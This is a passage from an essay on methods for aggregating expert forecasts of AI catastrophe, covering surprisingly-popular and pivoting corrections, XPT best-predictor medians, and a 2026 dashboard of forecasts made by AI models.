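Prelec contrasted evidence that is widely known with evidence concentrated in small groups, in an interview for Scientific American's *Hive Mind*. Concerned experts might say that this describes their situation well. But a small group can also have a concentrated mistake. Imagine 100 AI researchers, of whom 40 think the risk of extinction is above 5%. The 40 know how unusual their view is and predict 40% agreement. The other 60 have never met anyone who is worried and predict 10%. The average prediction is

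0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

so the worried view is surprisingly popular. It would be equally so if all 40 had got it from one mistaken essay. Prelec and colleagues showed that their rule finds the best answer under certain assumptions about how people vote, and a community that knows more about outsiders' opinions than they know about its own could easily violate them.

For numerical estimates, Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, developed a method called pivoting. The simplest version moves the group's average away from what people thought the average would be:

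corrected estimate = average + (average − predicted average)

Say a dish has 600 calories. Everyone has read the same label, which wrongly says 400. Each person also has some private information, such as having cooked a similar meal, and this information is right on average. If people give the label and their private information equal weight, their estimates average 500. When they predict each other's answers, they know that everyone else has seen the label but can only guess what private information others have. Their best guess for that is their own estimate, so on average they predict

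0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 500 = 450

The corrected estimate is 500 + (500 − 450) = 550, which is closer to the truth. Averaging had counted the label too heavily because it influenced everybody. In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley found in three experiments, two using real-world forecasts, that this minimal correction can significantly outperform the simple average. Rilling (2024) proposes a larger correction in *Neutral Pivoting*, which would help in this example but could overshoot if people had given the label little weight.

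The formula can give impossible probabilities of extinction. If a group's average is 5% and its members predicted that it would be 12%, the corrected probability is −2%. Using log odds would avoid this, but the model's assumptions would still be a problem. Palley and Soll suppose that people start with the same prior beliefs, see the same shared evidence and each have some private evidence as well. In the AI debate, most of the evidence is public, and people disagree about what it means. Someone who says 25% and expects others to say 3% may have no private evidence and may simply think that they reason badly. The formula would then treat her opinion of them as information about AI.

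The method also fails when everyone in a group defers completely. If all the members have adopted the same figure and expect the others to have done so, the average estimate equals the predicted one, so the correction is zero.

### The XPT's best predictors

The XPT scored individuals on how accurately they predicted other participants' forecasts, and those who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk it covered. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group on this score.

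| AI risk by 2100 | Everyone | Best predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% (29) | 0.24% (5) |
| A tenth of humanity dies, superforecasters | 2.13% (88) | 1.82% (16) |
| A tenth of humanity dies, AI experts | 12% (30) | 3% (5) |

Among the participants who best predicted others' forecasts, the experts' estimate of extinction is less than three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times among all participants. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the world, this is a reason to think the XPT's headline medians are too high. Hadshar mentions some evidence that they are, on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether that holds for questions about 2100, and the figures for the experts in this group come from only five people.

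Familiarity with the people being predicted could produce the same result. People often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think, so someone with a low estimate has an advantage in predicting superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates. Superforecasters also knew their own group well, and their advantage over the experts came from predicting other superforecasters.

The five best-scoring experts may have been good at understanding people they disagreed with, or they may already have thought more like the superforecasters, in which case the scores mostly show which experts resemble superforecasters. Telling these explanations apart would require checking how well the high scorers predicted a group whose estimates were much higher than their own.

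### Forecasts from AI models

AI models might seem to avoid the problem of shared deference, since they have no social ties to superforecasters and no reputation among them to protect. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four leading models. It shows their median forecast, updated as events unfold.

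The models gave a median probability of 0.47% that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and 6% by 2050. Their forecasts for 2100 are close to those the XPT's experts made four years earlier.

| A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | AIRO models, 2026 | LEAP experts, 2026 | XPT experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because of AI | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |
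| From any cause | 19% | 10% | 20% | 9% |

This match should not count as independent support for the experts, because the models' training text very probably includes the forums where concerned experts argue, the superforecasters' published reasoning and the XPT's own results. The models could have produced the match by combining this material well or by repeating a figure from it. By Barnett's test, an observer who knew what the training text contained might have predicted something like 12%.

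The models gave different forecasts for 2050, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their forecasts also changed with assumptions about AI progress. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would rise faster over the following six months than it had forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

But all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have probably learned from much of the same text. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. Researchers could at least measure how often the four are wrong together on questions that resolve within months, because such errors are easy to collect in large numbers, unlike people's errors about extinction.
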